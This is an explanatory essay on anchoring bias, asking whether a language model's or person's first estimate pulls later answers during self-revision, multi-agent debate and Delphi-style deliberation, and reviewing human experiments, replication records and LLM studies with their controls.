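# Do first estimates anchor language models when they revise their answers or deliberate in groups?

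## What it means for a first estimate to act as an anchor

Anchoring is a bias in which people tend to make estimates too close to a number they have seen or have in mind. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s. It could also affect large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, when users have them check their own drafts or have several copies discuss a problem before settling on an answer. In both cases, when the model writes its final answer, the text it is working from usually includes its first estimate, the answer it gave before any revision or discussion. If that estimate biases later answers towards it, revision and discussion are less useful than they appear.

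The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) gave the classic account of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They observed that people often estimate by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, usually too little, so different starting points lead to different answers. To demonstrate this, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 from the wheel and 45 in the group that got 65, and paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

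An anchor is a value that pulls a later estimate towards itself by more than its information warrants. A wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so any pull from its number is too much. If a diplomat had said "65", it would have been reasonable to move some way towards it.

### Measuring the pull

The usual measure is the anchoring index, which goes back to Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. It divides the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors:

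anchoring index = (median estimate under the high anchor − median estimate under the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36, so each extra point on the wheel raised the typical estimate by a little over a third of a point. The index is 0 if the anchors make no difference and 1 if people adopt them as their estimates. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) reports that human studies typically find an index of about 0.4 to 0.6.

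The choice of anchors affects the index. Jacowitz and Kahneman had a separate calibration group estimate each quantity with no anchor and set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers, so both were numbers people might have guessed unprompted. Outlandish anchors make the denominator larger however little the estimates move, so a small index doesn't necessarily show that anchoring was weak.

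For quantities with no upper limit, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) computes the same ratio on logarithms, so that an estimate half the true value counts as far off as one double it. Its anchors are the true value multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5. More usefully, it presents each number under two descriptions, once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as a figure from a reliable reference source. A sensible judge who is unsure of the answer should follow the reference figure and disregard the random one, and the difference between the two indices measures how far a model does so. Jhang points out that a model that already knows the answer may reasonably ignore both. A low index can therefore reflect either resistance to anchors or familiarity with the fact.

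### Outside numbers and self-generated ones

The wheel's number came from an outside source. Huang and colleagues give language models outside numbers in two ways. In one, the model must first say whether the quantity is higher or lower than the anchor (are there more or fewer than 2,500 fjords in Norway?) and then give a figure. In the other, an irrelevant number comes before the question, such as a remark that a slot machine stopped on 114 before a question about the weight of a pelican. The first method doesn't fully isolate the effect of the number, because the model's own answer of "higher" or "lower" also stays in the conversation.

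The starting value can also come from the person making the estimate. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Nobody can finish that calculation in five seconds, so the students presumably multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated. The first three terms multiply to 336 in descending order but only 6 in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending group and 512 for the ascending group, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

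A model revising its own work faces self-generated anchors of this kind, which are harder to study. The experimenters chose the order of the terms but not the partial product each student started from, so the index has no denominator. A partial product, unlike a number from a wheel, also gives correct but incomplete information about the answer.

### How a language model sees its earlier answer

A language model produces text by continuing the text it receives. It draws on the numerical weights set during training and on its context, which is the text of the current request and what the model has written so far. OpenAI's developer documentation defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a single request can use.

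A model carries nothing from one answer to the next except the text it is given. Anthropic, which makes Claude, explains in *Using the Messages API* that its interface is stateless by default, so a developer has to send the full conversation with every request. A chatbot appears to remember what it said a minute ago only because the software has pasted it back in. Developers can also write the earlier "assistant" messages themselves, so an experimenter can blank out a model's first answer or swap it for one the model never gave. People remember the figures they have named, so no one can do this to a human participant, as Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*.

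Statelessness has exceptions. Anthropic is testing threads that keep the conversation on its own servers. OpenAI offers stored conversations and, on some models, a setting that feeds the reasoning from earlier turns into the next answer. Deleting the visible answer hides very little from the model if the reasoning behind it remains.

### Self-revision, debate and the Delphi method

In self-revision, a model receives its own earlier answer and a request to check, criticise or improve it. In a self-revision loop, software feeds each new version back to the model, so every revision is made with an earlier answer in the context.

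In deliberation, several people or models see one another's answers over one or more rounds and may change their own. Language models commonly do this through multi-agent debate. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which several agents answer independently, read one another's answers and arguments, and revise their own answers before a majority vote decides. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) uses three copies of one model. After an independent first round, each copy receives the question, its own previous response and the other two responses, and answers again. Each debating agent may therefore be pulled toward both its own earlier answer and its peers' answers.

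Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) specify in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* that their agents' first answers are independent only in the sense that the agents have not communicated. Copies of one model have the same training, so they can be expected to share many mistakes even before they communicate.

The human precedent is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed to get a reliable consensus from a group of experts. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes it as a series of questionnaires interspersed with controlled feedback of opinion. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists three features. Members give their opinions individually and anonymously. The organisers report these opinions back between rounds, usually as a statistical summary. The group's answer is a statistic, so members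 don't have to negotiate a text. Anonymity keeps an expert's reputation from swaying the others, but each expert still sees the group's opinions and remembers his or her own first figure.

### When staying close to the first estimate is rational

A first estimate sums up what the judge knew, so if the judge has learned nothing since, there is no reason to change it. Even starting from a convenient value and adjusting it is often a decent method. Tversky and Kahneman called this and the other shortcuts they studied "highly economical and usually effective", but insisted that the errors they cause are systematic. A final answer's resemblance to the first is therefore not, by itself, evidence of bias.

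Probability theory gives a sharper standard, the martingale property: a rational judge's next change of belief cannot be predicted from the present belief alone. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, write it as

E[Δb | b_prior = p] = 0, for every p between 0 and 1,

where b_prior is the probability the judge assigns now and Δb is the change to come. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a merger at 70% and is about to read a report. If she thinks there is a two-in-three chance that the report will lift her to 85%, then the remaining possibility has to take her down to 40%, because two thirds of 85 plus one third of 40 is 70. If the possible outcomes averaged 75, she ought to be at 75 already. Her belief may well jump once she reads the report. What it may not do is drift in a direction that someone could have foretold from the 70% alone.

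He and colleagues turn this into a test for language models. Over many questions, they regress the change in belief on the initial belief and use the slope as a score. If a model's answers that start at 70% end up at 75% on average, and those that start at 30% end up at 25%, the slope is 0.25. This positive slope indicates belief entrenchment, a predictable drift further in the direction the model already leaned. A negative slope would mean that the model habitually moves back towards the middle.

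The test measures entrenchment and can miss insufficient adjustment, a different fault that matters for anchoring. A model that never changes its estimate, whatever the evidence, has a slope of exactly zero and passes. A model that always moves half as far as the evidence warrants also passes, because the warranted moves average zero and so do moves half that size. A good score is therefore little evidence that a model adjusts enough.

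The same property applies when no evidence arrives. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer one multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers accumulating in the context. Those answers came from the model itself and add no new information about the world, so the average probabilities should stay level. In an example with the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, they shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Settling does not show that the early answers had no influence, because they can help determine where the probabilities settle. Samples drawn independently, with no earlier answers in the context, cannot drift in this way.

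### Three explanations for one outcome

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), debating models finished with the option they had started with in 92.2–96.6% of cases, depending on the setting. At least three different processes can leave a final answer close to the first, so what looks like stubbornness may be something else.

One explanation for a final answer that matches the first is that the same knowledge produced the same answer again. The weights and the question have not changed, so the model might have given that answer on the tenth attempt without seeing the other nine. Under anchoring, the earlier answer influences the final estimate, which would have been different if the context had contained a different number. The remaining explanation is conformity, which means changing an answer because others hold a different one, whatever the quality of their reasons.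 Conformity can bring a group back to its first answer if the minority adopts the first-round majority's view. Similarly, an agent that changes its answer in one round may change it back in the next because its peers kept theirs.

We can't tell from a transcript which of these happened. He and colleagues make the same point about belief updates, where a single example is rarely enough to tell a justified change from a biased one. To tell the difference, we have to compare the run with another in which something is missing or different.

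The simplest comparison is to ask the model the same question again in an empty context and count how often the answer recurs. Hao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o this way on 198 difficult science questions, and pairs of separate attempts disagreed 22.4% of the time. When the model could see a fixed earlier answer and was only asked to answer again, it changed 8.8% of its answers. When the prompt told it to reconsider, it changed 16.7%. Most of the agreement therefore comes from the model drawing on the same knowledge each time, and seeing the earlier answer seems to add some more. This extra agreement isn't necessarily harmful, because if a model's two attempts are equally likely to be right, keeping the first doesn't make it less accurate.

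However, sampling afresh removes the request to reconsider and the rest of the conversation as well as the first answer. The gap between 8.8% and 16.7% suggests that the wording of such requests matters a good deal. Kumaran and colleagues made a tighter comparison by keeping the request and the conversation and replacing only the model's answer with "xx". When the model also receives no advice, any remaining changes of answer come from random sampling and small differences in the prompt.

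A hidden prior is an estimate that has been recorded but kept from whoever makes the next estimate, even if that is the same judge or model. Hiding a number is different from telling a model to ignore it, and it is easy to do badly. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) let models remove details such as gender from a question and put it to a copy of themselves. The models removed most of what they should have, but often left in pronouns that revealed the person's gender. A written critique saying that "the figure looks a little high" would leak a hidden estimate in much the same way.

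The most direct test of anchoring is to replace the model's earlier answer with a different one. If the model returns to its original answer, it is relying on what it knows; if it ends up near the planted value, it is relying on the text in front of it. Planting a high value in some runs and a low one in others also makes it possible to compute an anchoring index for an answer the model takes to be its own, because the index divides by the difference between the two planted values. The model has to be unsure about the question, since it can just work out the answer to an easy one again. The test can also vary whom the earlier answer is attributed to. Choice-supportive bias, which is greater confidence in an option because one has already chosen it, should appear only when the model takes the earlier answer for its own, whereas a plain anchor should influence the model whoever is said to have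 given it.

None of this isolates conformity. That requires a reflection control, in which the agents get the same number of revision turns without seeing one another's answers. Batra and colleagues report every effect of debate as a difference from such a control. Hao and colleagues found that, on questions where five GPT-4o agents had initially disagreed, 37% of answers changed on reconsideration even when the agents saw no one else's answers. A study without the control could have attributed those changes to social influence. But the reflection control leaves each agent's own earlier answer in view, so it cannot distinguish anchoring from repeated knowledge. Separating all three explanations requires varying the agent's own answer and the others' answers independently. Kumaran and colleagues come close. They show or hide the model's own answer, and they vary whether advice supposedly from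 a second model agrees, disagrees or is absent.

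## Experiments on people revising their own estimates

In the multiplication task in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the students who saw the small numbers first gave lower final estimates, even though they probably adjusted far more. If every student multiplied the first three terms before time ran out, that group raised its starting value about 85-fold and the other group less than sevenfold. But nobody recorded the students' starting values, so this is a guess.

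### Starting from a number known to be wrong

The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich got round this by choosing questions whose starting value is easy to predict, such as the year George Washington was elected President and the freezing point of vodka. Few people know either answer, but most Americans know that the country declared independence in 1776 and that water freezes at 0 °C, and they can work from there. They also know that the starting value is wrong and whether the right answer is higher or lower.

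*Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (Epley and Gilovich, 2001) reports three studies. In the first, people talked through their answers, and they described adjusting from an anchor only when they had come up with it themselves. In the other two, participants nodded or shook their heads while answering. Epley and Gilovich reasoned that people who adjust keep checking whether their estimate is plausible yet, and that nodding makes them accept one sooner. Participants who nodded did stay closer to the anchor than those who shook their heads, again only when the anchor was self-generated.

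Epley and Gilovich reported in *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) that such adjustments do tend to fall short. Their explanation, in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, is that people stop at the first value that seems plausible. For example, someone who thinks vodka could freeze anywhere between −10 °C and −40 °C starts from water's freezing point, 0 °C, and stops near −10 °C.

The replication record for this work is poor. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to replicate the last of these papers, one failed and one mixed. The failed one found evidence against the claim that warning people about anchoring changes how far they adjust. The mixed one found robust anchoring, but warnings, mental load and enjoyment of hard thinking did not affect it. The evidence that anchoring occurs is therefore stronger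 than the evidence about what causes it.

These questions also differ from ordinary revision. People who start from 1776 when estimating the year of Washington's election already know that 1776 is wrong. A considered first estimate is a person's best guess, so they have no reason to think it is too high rather than too low. Studies of self-generated anchors show how people adjust from a number they have already rejected, which is easier than doubting a number they believe.

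### Two accounts of the pull

Epley and Gilovich's account is usually called insufficient adjustment. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, turned it into a formula precise enough to fail:

adjustment(t) = ⌊t ÷ pause⌋ × strength, while t < number × pause

adjustment(t) = number × strength, from then on

Here t is the time since the person began, strength is the size of each step, pause is the time each step takes, and number is how many steps the person takes before stopping. The brackets round down, because a person halfway through a step has not yet moved. If the formula is right, people in a hurry should end up closer to the anchor.

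Röseler and colleagues tested whether time pressure strengthens anchoring in four studies with 898 participants in total. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below some figure. Estimates averaged 1,567 km longer after high hints than after low ones. Half of the participants had about two minutes and took a median of 124 seconds, against 266 for the rest, but the hints did not affect their estimates significantly more. In another study, 368 people saw an example answer and then typed their own, taking about 4 seconds under time pressure and 10 without it. The example influenced their answers about equally in both conditions. Pooled over all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

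The simple model clearly failed here, but the studies had limitations. In the river study, the hurried group did not report feeling more hurried than the others. Two of the four studies used unusual response formats that weakened or eliminated anchoring, so there was little effect for time pressure to strengthen. All four used anchors supplied by the experimenters, whereas Epley and Gilovich's argument concerned anchors that people generate themselves. Röseler and colleagues propose dropping the assumption that people adjust in only one direction, since someone may move away from an anchor and then partly back.

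Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack set out the rival account, selective accessibility, in *Explaining the enigmatic anchoring effect* and *Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm* (1999). It explains anchoring without adjustment. In their account, a person deciding whether the Mississippi is longer than 2,000 miles tests the idea that it is about that long and recalls facts that fit, such as how much of the continent it crosses. Those facts are then the easiest to recall when the person estimates its length.

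Bahník and Strack report supporting evidence in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*. People who had compared New York's average annual temperature with a very high figure then gave higher estimates for winter, but not for summer. The high figure had presumably made them think of hot summer days, which a question about summer brings to mind anyway.

Other tests have counted against the theory. FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge* lists one attempt to replicate a key result, and that attempt, by Harris and colleagues (2019), failed. Röseler and colleagues consider the model falsified, partly because of later work by Bahník himself. Simmons and colleagues (2010) had argued that the two accounts are complementary. In their experiments, people did adjust from numbers that someone else had supplied, but uncertainty about which direction to adjust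 made the adjustment hard to detect.

The dispute matters for revision because the two accounts imply different remedies. If people stop adjusting too soon, more time, more effort or another round should help. If the problem is which facts the first estimate brought to mind, another round on the same facts will achieve little, as will hiding the number once people have thought of reasons for it. Contrary reasons should help, as should a delay long enough for the first reasons to fade from memory. The failed time-pressure tests count against the first set of remedies. There is better evidence that contrary reasons and delay help, though both might work even if selective accessibility is wrong.

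### How large and how reliable the effect is

Among other questions, Jacowitz and Kahneman asked students the length of the Mississippi. The median answer was 800 miles with no anchor, 300 after a question that included the figure 70 miles, and 1,500 after one that included 2,000 miles. The anchoring index is the difference between the two anchored medians divided by the difference between the anchors, which is 1,200 ÷ 1,930, or about 0.62.

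In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated four of these questions as part of Many Labs, a project that ran the same short experiments on 36 samples totalling 6,344 people. All four anchoring effects were statistically significant in every sample. Most findings in psychology replicate much less consistently, and two of the 13 effects tested in the same project did not replicate.

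Klein and colleagues found that the high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, depending on the question, compared with 0.93 in the original study. This difference doesn't show that anchoring had grown, because the original figure came from a correlation averaged over 15 questions in a different design. The movement in the project's raw data looks ordinary. People who read that Chicago had more than 200,000 inhabitants gave a mean estimate of 1.03 million, and people who read that it had fewer than 5 million gave a mean of 3.00 million, for an index (on means) of about 0.41.

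Those participants read true statements about Chicago, and they could reasonably have assumed that a figure such as "fewer than 5 million" was chosen to be near the answer. Some of the shift in estimates in this replication, the most successful one, may therefore be a reasonable response to a hint.

The largest meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, also finds that anchors influence people's estimates. Its 2,601 effect sizes average 0.825 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884), and the effect stays large after corrections for publication bias. But the results vary widely, and chance doesn't explain about 94% of the variation between them. The effect is weaker or absent when the anchor is random, when it belongs to a different kind of quantity, when people merely happen to see it, and when they have incentives to be accurate. A person's own first estimate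 is not random and concerns the right quantity, and the person has good reason to think it informative. If the laboratory pattern carries over, people's own estimates should influence them more than random numbers do.

### Asking the same person twice

One way to find out how much a first guess constrains a second is to average the two. If the second guess merely repeats the first, the average is no better than either. If their errors are unrelated, averaging helps a good deal. For two guesses that are equally accurate on average,

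mean squared error of the average = mean squared error of one guess × (1 + ρ) ÷ 2,

where ρ is the correlation between the two errors, counting any bias the guesses share as part of the error. With ρ = 1 nothing is gained, and with ρ = 0 the error halves.

Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, ran this test on 428 people, with eight questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Participants didn't know at first that they would be asked for a second guess. Some had to give one immediately, and the others three weeks later. Averaging the two guesses cut the error by about 6.5% in the immediate group and 16% in the delayed group. Under the formula, those reductions correspond to error correlations of very roughly 0.87 and 0.68. Vul and Pashler found that an immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as a guess from another person,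 and a second guess after three weeks helped about a third as much.

The delay probably helped because people had forgotten their first answer or the reasoning behind it. That is the natural explanation if first guesses act as anchors. But what a person happens to remember about airports also changes over three weeks, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Even after the delay, a person's second guess helped much less than a stranger's guess. Much of the similarity between a person's two guesses must come from stable knowledge and stable mistakes, which remain even when the person forgets the first number.

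Vul and Pashler's participants were, if anything, less accurate on their second estimate than on their first. The gain in accuracy came from averaging the two, so participants would have lost it by replacing the first estimate with the second.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to get the same benefit without the three-week wait by changing the instructions. Their participants estimated the dates of historical events. One group then gave a second estimate without further instructions. The other had to assume that the first estimate was off the mark, think of reasons why, decide whether those reasons made it too high or too low, and then give a new estimate. Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy by about 4% in this group and by well under 1% in the group that just guessed again. The 4% gain was about half of what people would have got by averaging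 with another participant. White and Antonakis (2013) disputed the finding, arguing that the advantage over a plain second guess depends on how one scores accuracy.

### Considering the opposite

Herzog and Hertwig's instructions are a version of an older remedy for anchoring, "consider the opposite", in which people look for reasons why a number might be wrong before they settle on their own estimate. If an anchor works by bringing to mind facts that support it, as selective accessibility holds, then thinking of facts against it should weaken its effect.

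Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested whether asking German car experts to argue against an anchor reduced its effect. A researcher brought a real ten-year-old car to mechanics and dealers, mentioned a value of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks, and asked what the car was worth. The experts who heard the higher figure valued the car about 1,000 marks above those who heard the lower one. For some of the experts, the researcher added that a friend had thought the figure too high (or too low), and asked what could be said against it. This reduced the gap to about 350 marks, and the anchoring index fell from a little under a half to about a sixth.

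This is a large improvement, and *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also finds weaker anchoring in studies with debiasing interventions. But the researcher told the experts which way the anchor was supposed to be wrong, and each time that was the useful direction. The friend's opinion was also evidence, so some experts may have moved out of deference to the friend without coming up with any arguments. People who doubt their own first estimates get neither kind of help and have to work out the direction alone, as Herzog and Hertwig's participants did. That may partly explain why those participants' gain was small.

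### Other people's estimates, and doing without one's own

Often the new information at the revision stage is someone else's answer. Psychologists who study advice measure how much of the original estimate survives:

weight on own estimate = (advice − final estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose you date an invention to 1850, an adviser says 1900, and you settle on 1865. You moved 15 of the 50 years toward the adviser's date, so the weight on your own estimate is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. If you and the adviser are equally well informed and make unrelated errors, you do best to average the two estimates, which gives yours a weight of 0.5.

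People usually give their own first estimate more weight than an adviser's. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) had participants estimate dates, see an adviser's estimate and then revise. On average, participants gave their own first answer about 70% of the weight. Yaniv and Kleinberger called this egocentric discounting and attributed it to people knowing the reasons for their own estimate but seeing only the adviser's number. This resembles anchoring on a first estimate, but it has a different cause and remedy, because an adviser who gave good reasons should get more weight even if the first estimate stayed in plain view.

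In one of the time-pressure studies by Röseler and colleagues, people saw anchors presented as other participants' answers without first giving an estimate of their own. Their answers moved strongly towards those anchors, whereas people who already have an answer discount such numbers. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to compare the sizes of the effects, but they suggest that committing to an estimate makes people less responsive to other people's numbers as well as to their knowledge.

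*Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) is the closest human test of withholding a prior. In three studies, participants estimated the calories in foods using other people's estimates. Participants in the "full-view" condition knew what the food was and could form an opinion before seeing the others' estimates. Those in the "blindfold" condition did not know what the food was and had only the others' estimates to go on. The blindfolded participants were more accurate in all three studies. They weighted the estimates evenly, while the full-view participants stuck close to their own opinions and so neglected much of the information in the others' estimates.

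This result is striking because the blindfolded participants did better with strictly less information. But the blindfold kept them from seeing the question as well as from forming a first estimate. A judge whose first estimate is merely hidden can still read the question and form the same opinion again. The result also doesn't show that nobody should form an opinion first, since the estimates that the blindfolded participants combined so well came from people who had looked at the food and made up their own minds. It supports having some people estimate independently and someone without an estimate of their own combine the answers.

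### A null result among peer reviewers

Academic peer review seems a good place to look for anchoring outside the laboratory. At many computer science conferences, reviewers score a paper, the authors reply, and the reviewers may then change their scores, but they seldom do. At the 2016 NeurIPS conference, a leading venue for machine learning, fewer than 10% of reviews changed in score after the authors' replies. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) investigated whether reviewers were anchoring on their first scores.

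In the experiment, 108 researchers, mostly doctoral students in computer science, each reviewed the same invented paper in a one-to-one video meeting. An animated chart showed the paper's main result. The 54 people in the control group saw the animation, in which the paper's method raised a rating from 2.21 to 2.63. The other 54 saw only a frozen first frame, where the rating reached 2.23. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to be surprised that they had seen no animation, quietly repaired the page and asked them to reload it and revise their reviews.

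Reviewers may keep a score low to penalise authors for a mistake even after the authors have corrected it, and that would look like anchoring. The deception avoided this problem because it made the frozen chart look like a fault in the web page rather than the authors' mistake. If the reviewers in the frozen-chart group were not anchored, their revised scores should match those of the control group.

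| Average score | Frozen chart | After the repair | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores matched the control group's, or nearly did. Liu and colleagues measured the difference as the probability that a randomly chosen control score is higher than a randomly chosen revised one, with ties split evenly, so 0.5 means no difference. This probability was 0.50 for the overall score. It was 0.49 for Evaluation, the category for how well the evidence supported the paper's conclusions, where the revised scores were slightly higher.

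Of the 54 reviewers, 39 (72%) left their overall score unchanged after seeing a twentyfold improvement in the main result. Reviewers in the control group, who saw the better chart from the start, scored the paper only half a point higher on average, so most of the 54 had little reason to change their scores. A study that only counted changes might well have mistaken this for anchoring.

This null result is quite informative for the Evaluation score, but much less so for the overall score. For Evaluation, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 0.59, which excludes the 0.64 that Liu and colleagues measured before the repair, so the reviewers did not just keep their old scores. For the overall score, the interval runs from 0.40 to 0.61, which includes the 0.59 measured before the repair. A quarter of the original gap between the groups remained after revision, and the trial was too small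 to tell whether that remainder was anchoring or noise. Liu and colleagues had planned for enough participants to detect a difference of a quarter of a point, but the scores varied more than they had assumed.

Even so, there are good reasons why these reviewers might anchor less than people guessing the length of a river. They learned something decisive, and also that a technical fault had caused their first view of the chart, which discredits the original score in a way that an ordinary second look does not. They could also see what had changed and in which direction, which people doubting their own estimates usually cannot. The scales were short and came with written descriptions, so a reviewer could choose the description that now fitted and ignore the earlier number.

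Confidence may matter too. Among the 41 reviewers in each group who felt at least fairly confident, revised and control scores both averaged 6.00. Among the 13 in each group who felt less confident, revised scores averaged 5.62 and control scores 6.15. Groups of 13 are very small and the analysis was exploratory, but the difference is in the direction the laboratory work would suggest, since people in those experiments are nearly always guessing at things they don't know.

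Each reviewer in the trial also revised in private, without interacting with co-reviewers or authors. Liu and colleagues point out that reviewers whose colleagues can see their scores may defend a first position to protect their image. This could keep scores from changing at real conferences even if nobody is anchored.

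## Studies of Delphi panels and other human groups

On a committee, people may defend a first opinion because colleagues have heard it, or drop it because someone senior disagrees. The Delphi method keeps panel members apart to prevent both, but in most versions they still see the group's average, which could anchor them, as could their own first estimates.

### A Delphi exercise, step by step

In the original Delphi exercise, at RAND in the early 1950s, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Four were economists, and the others were a systems analyst, an electronics engineer and a specialist in physical vulnerability. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After several more questionnaires the range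 was 167 to 360, so the ratio of the highest answer to the lowest had fallen from 100 to about 2.

Nobody could check the answer, so the exercise showed only that the experts came to agree. Between rounds, Dalkey and Helmer passed on data that one of the experts had asked for and considerations that one of them had raised. Unlike in most later Delphi studies, they tried to keep the experts from seeing each other's estimates.

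Later Delphi organisers usually send panellists the group's figures. OBrien (1978), in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, describes the standard procedure. Each panellist answers a questionnaire privately. The organisers then send everyone the median answer and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers. Panellists reconsider, and those whose answers were out of line with the group's give their reasons in writing. The organisers circulate these reasons anonymously and repeat the process until the answers stop changing much. The median of the last round usually serves as the group's answer.

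This procedure shields panellists from senior colleagues, keeps the most talkative member from wearing the others down, and lets people change their minds without anyone noticing. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, identify two pressures towards consensus that still remain, the wish to fit in and the assumption that other people know something. They add that when panellists report their confidence, it may be a sign of status and a poor guide to expertise.

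The paperwork also adds some pressure to conform. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which only panellists outside the interquartile range have to defend their answers or re-evaluate them. For a busy expert with an unusual opinion, moving towards the group is the quickest way to finish the form.

### Panels that received false feedback

OBrien lists three experiments that tested whether a false group average would move people's opinions, the earliest by Cyphert and Gant (1970) in teacher education. In all three, the panel's mean opinion moved towards the invented figures in the second round.

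*Experiments in Delphi Methodology*, by Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer, describes one of the three round by round. A class of 21 transport planners rated the importance of nine goals for a new transport link on a nine-point scale. After the first round, the organisers showed them a false distribution of ratings for the goal of keeping costs down, centred much lower than the real one. Several participants lowered their ratings in the second round. The group then saw its real second-round ratings, and in the third round the distribution returned to roughly its original shape, but a little lower than in the first round.

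Scheibe and colleagues attributed the lower ratings that remained to a lasting effect of the false feedback, which is doubtful. The goal's mean fell from 6.14 in the first round to 5.86 in the last, but four of the other eight goals, whose feedback was genuine, moved at least as far. The temporary shift and the rebound are better evidence that the feedback had an effect. Participants moved back toward their own first ratings, either because they were anchored on them or because they had never changed their minds about costs. Scheibe and colleagues offered an explanation closer to conformity, that participants went back once the group no longer seemed so far from their original position. They also found that the participants who conformed most to the majority were less satisfied with the process, and suspected that some had decided to "capitulate, but only on paper".

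A Portland State University thesis, *The statistical manipulation of Delphi statements*, used a better control. Two groups judged the same 30 statements. One group received false statistics on 15 of them and the other on the remaining 15, so every statement had a comparison group that received genuine feedback. The false statistics largely moved the panels to the desired values, and extra rounds strengthened the effect.

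Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, found much less movement. They asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about upcoming events. Participants gave an answer, a reason and a confidence rating for each question, then saw between 6 and 18 answers with reasons from earlier participants. Two-thirds of these answers always disagreed with the participant's. Participants then saw their original answer and reason again and could revise them. In the condition with the most changes, they changed just over one answer in ten.

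Part of the difference must come from the answer format, since people can move by one point on a nine-point scale but can only change a yes-or-no answer by reversing it. Bolger and colleagues also suspect that participants interpreted the opposing reasons in favour of the answer they had already given, which would be choice-supportive bias or something close to it. But participants were about 77% confident on average and their first answers were mostly right, so much of their reluctance to change was justified.

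Changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out, so accuracy did not improve. This is weaker evidence against Delphi than it seems, because everyone saw a majority against them whether they were right or wrong. The majority therefore carried no information about the answer, and only the written reasons could have helped.

Participants in Delphi studies sometimes revise their scores for reasons other than the influence of other people. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* (2020) collected 2,298 reasons that participants in three surveys gave for changing their scores. The most common reason, at about a fifth of the total, was having had time to reflect. Nearly as many reasons involved trying to think as someone else would, and participants attributed about two thirds of these to having seen other participants' scores. These proportions are rough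 because people may not know why they changed their scores, but they are a good reason to include a reflection control in Delphi studies too.

### Whether the estimates get better

Convergence is the most reliable result of a Delphi exercise. Dalkey reported that a wide spread in the first round usually narrows with each later round. The studies with false feedback show that a panel will also converge on a made-up figure, so agreement is poor evidence of accuracy. OBrien mentions that many panellists drop out, about 80% in one study. If the people with unusual opinions are the ones who leave, the answers converge without anyone changing their mind.

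In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the studies that measured accuracy. Delphi panels did better than the plain average of people who had not interacted in 12 studies, did worse in two and tied in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, did worse in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures.

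These counts favour Delphi, but they don't measure how large the gains were, and they give small and large studies equal weight. The comparison with averages is the more useful of the two here because both groups start from private estimates, so any advantage comes from feedback and revision. OBrien, reviewing earlier studies, was more sceptical and judged the method still unproven after 25 years of use. In several of the comparisons he examined, the researchers had altered Delphi or the discussion groups so heavily that the results were weak evidence about either.

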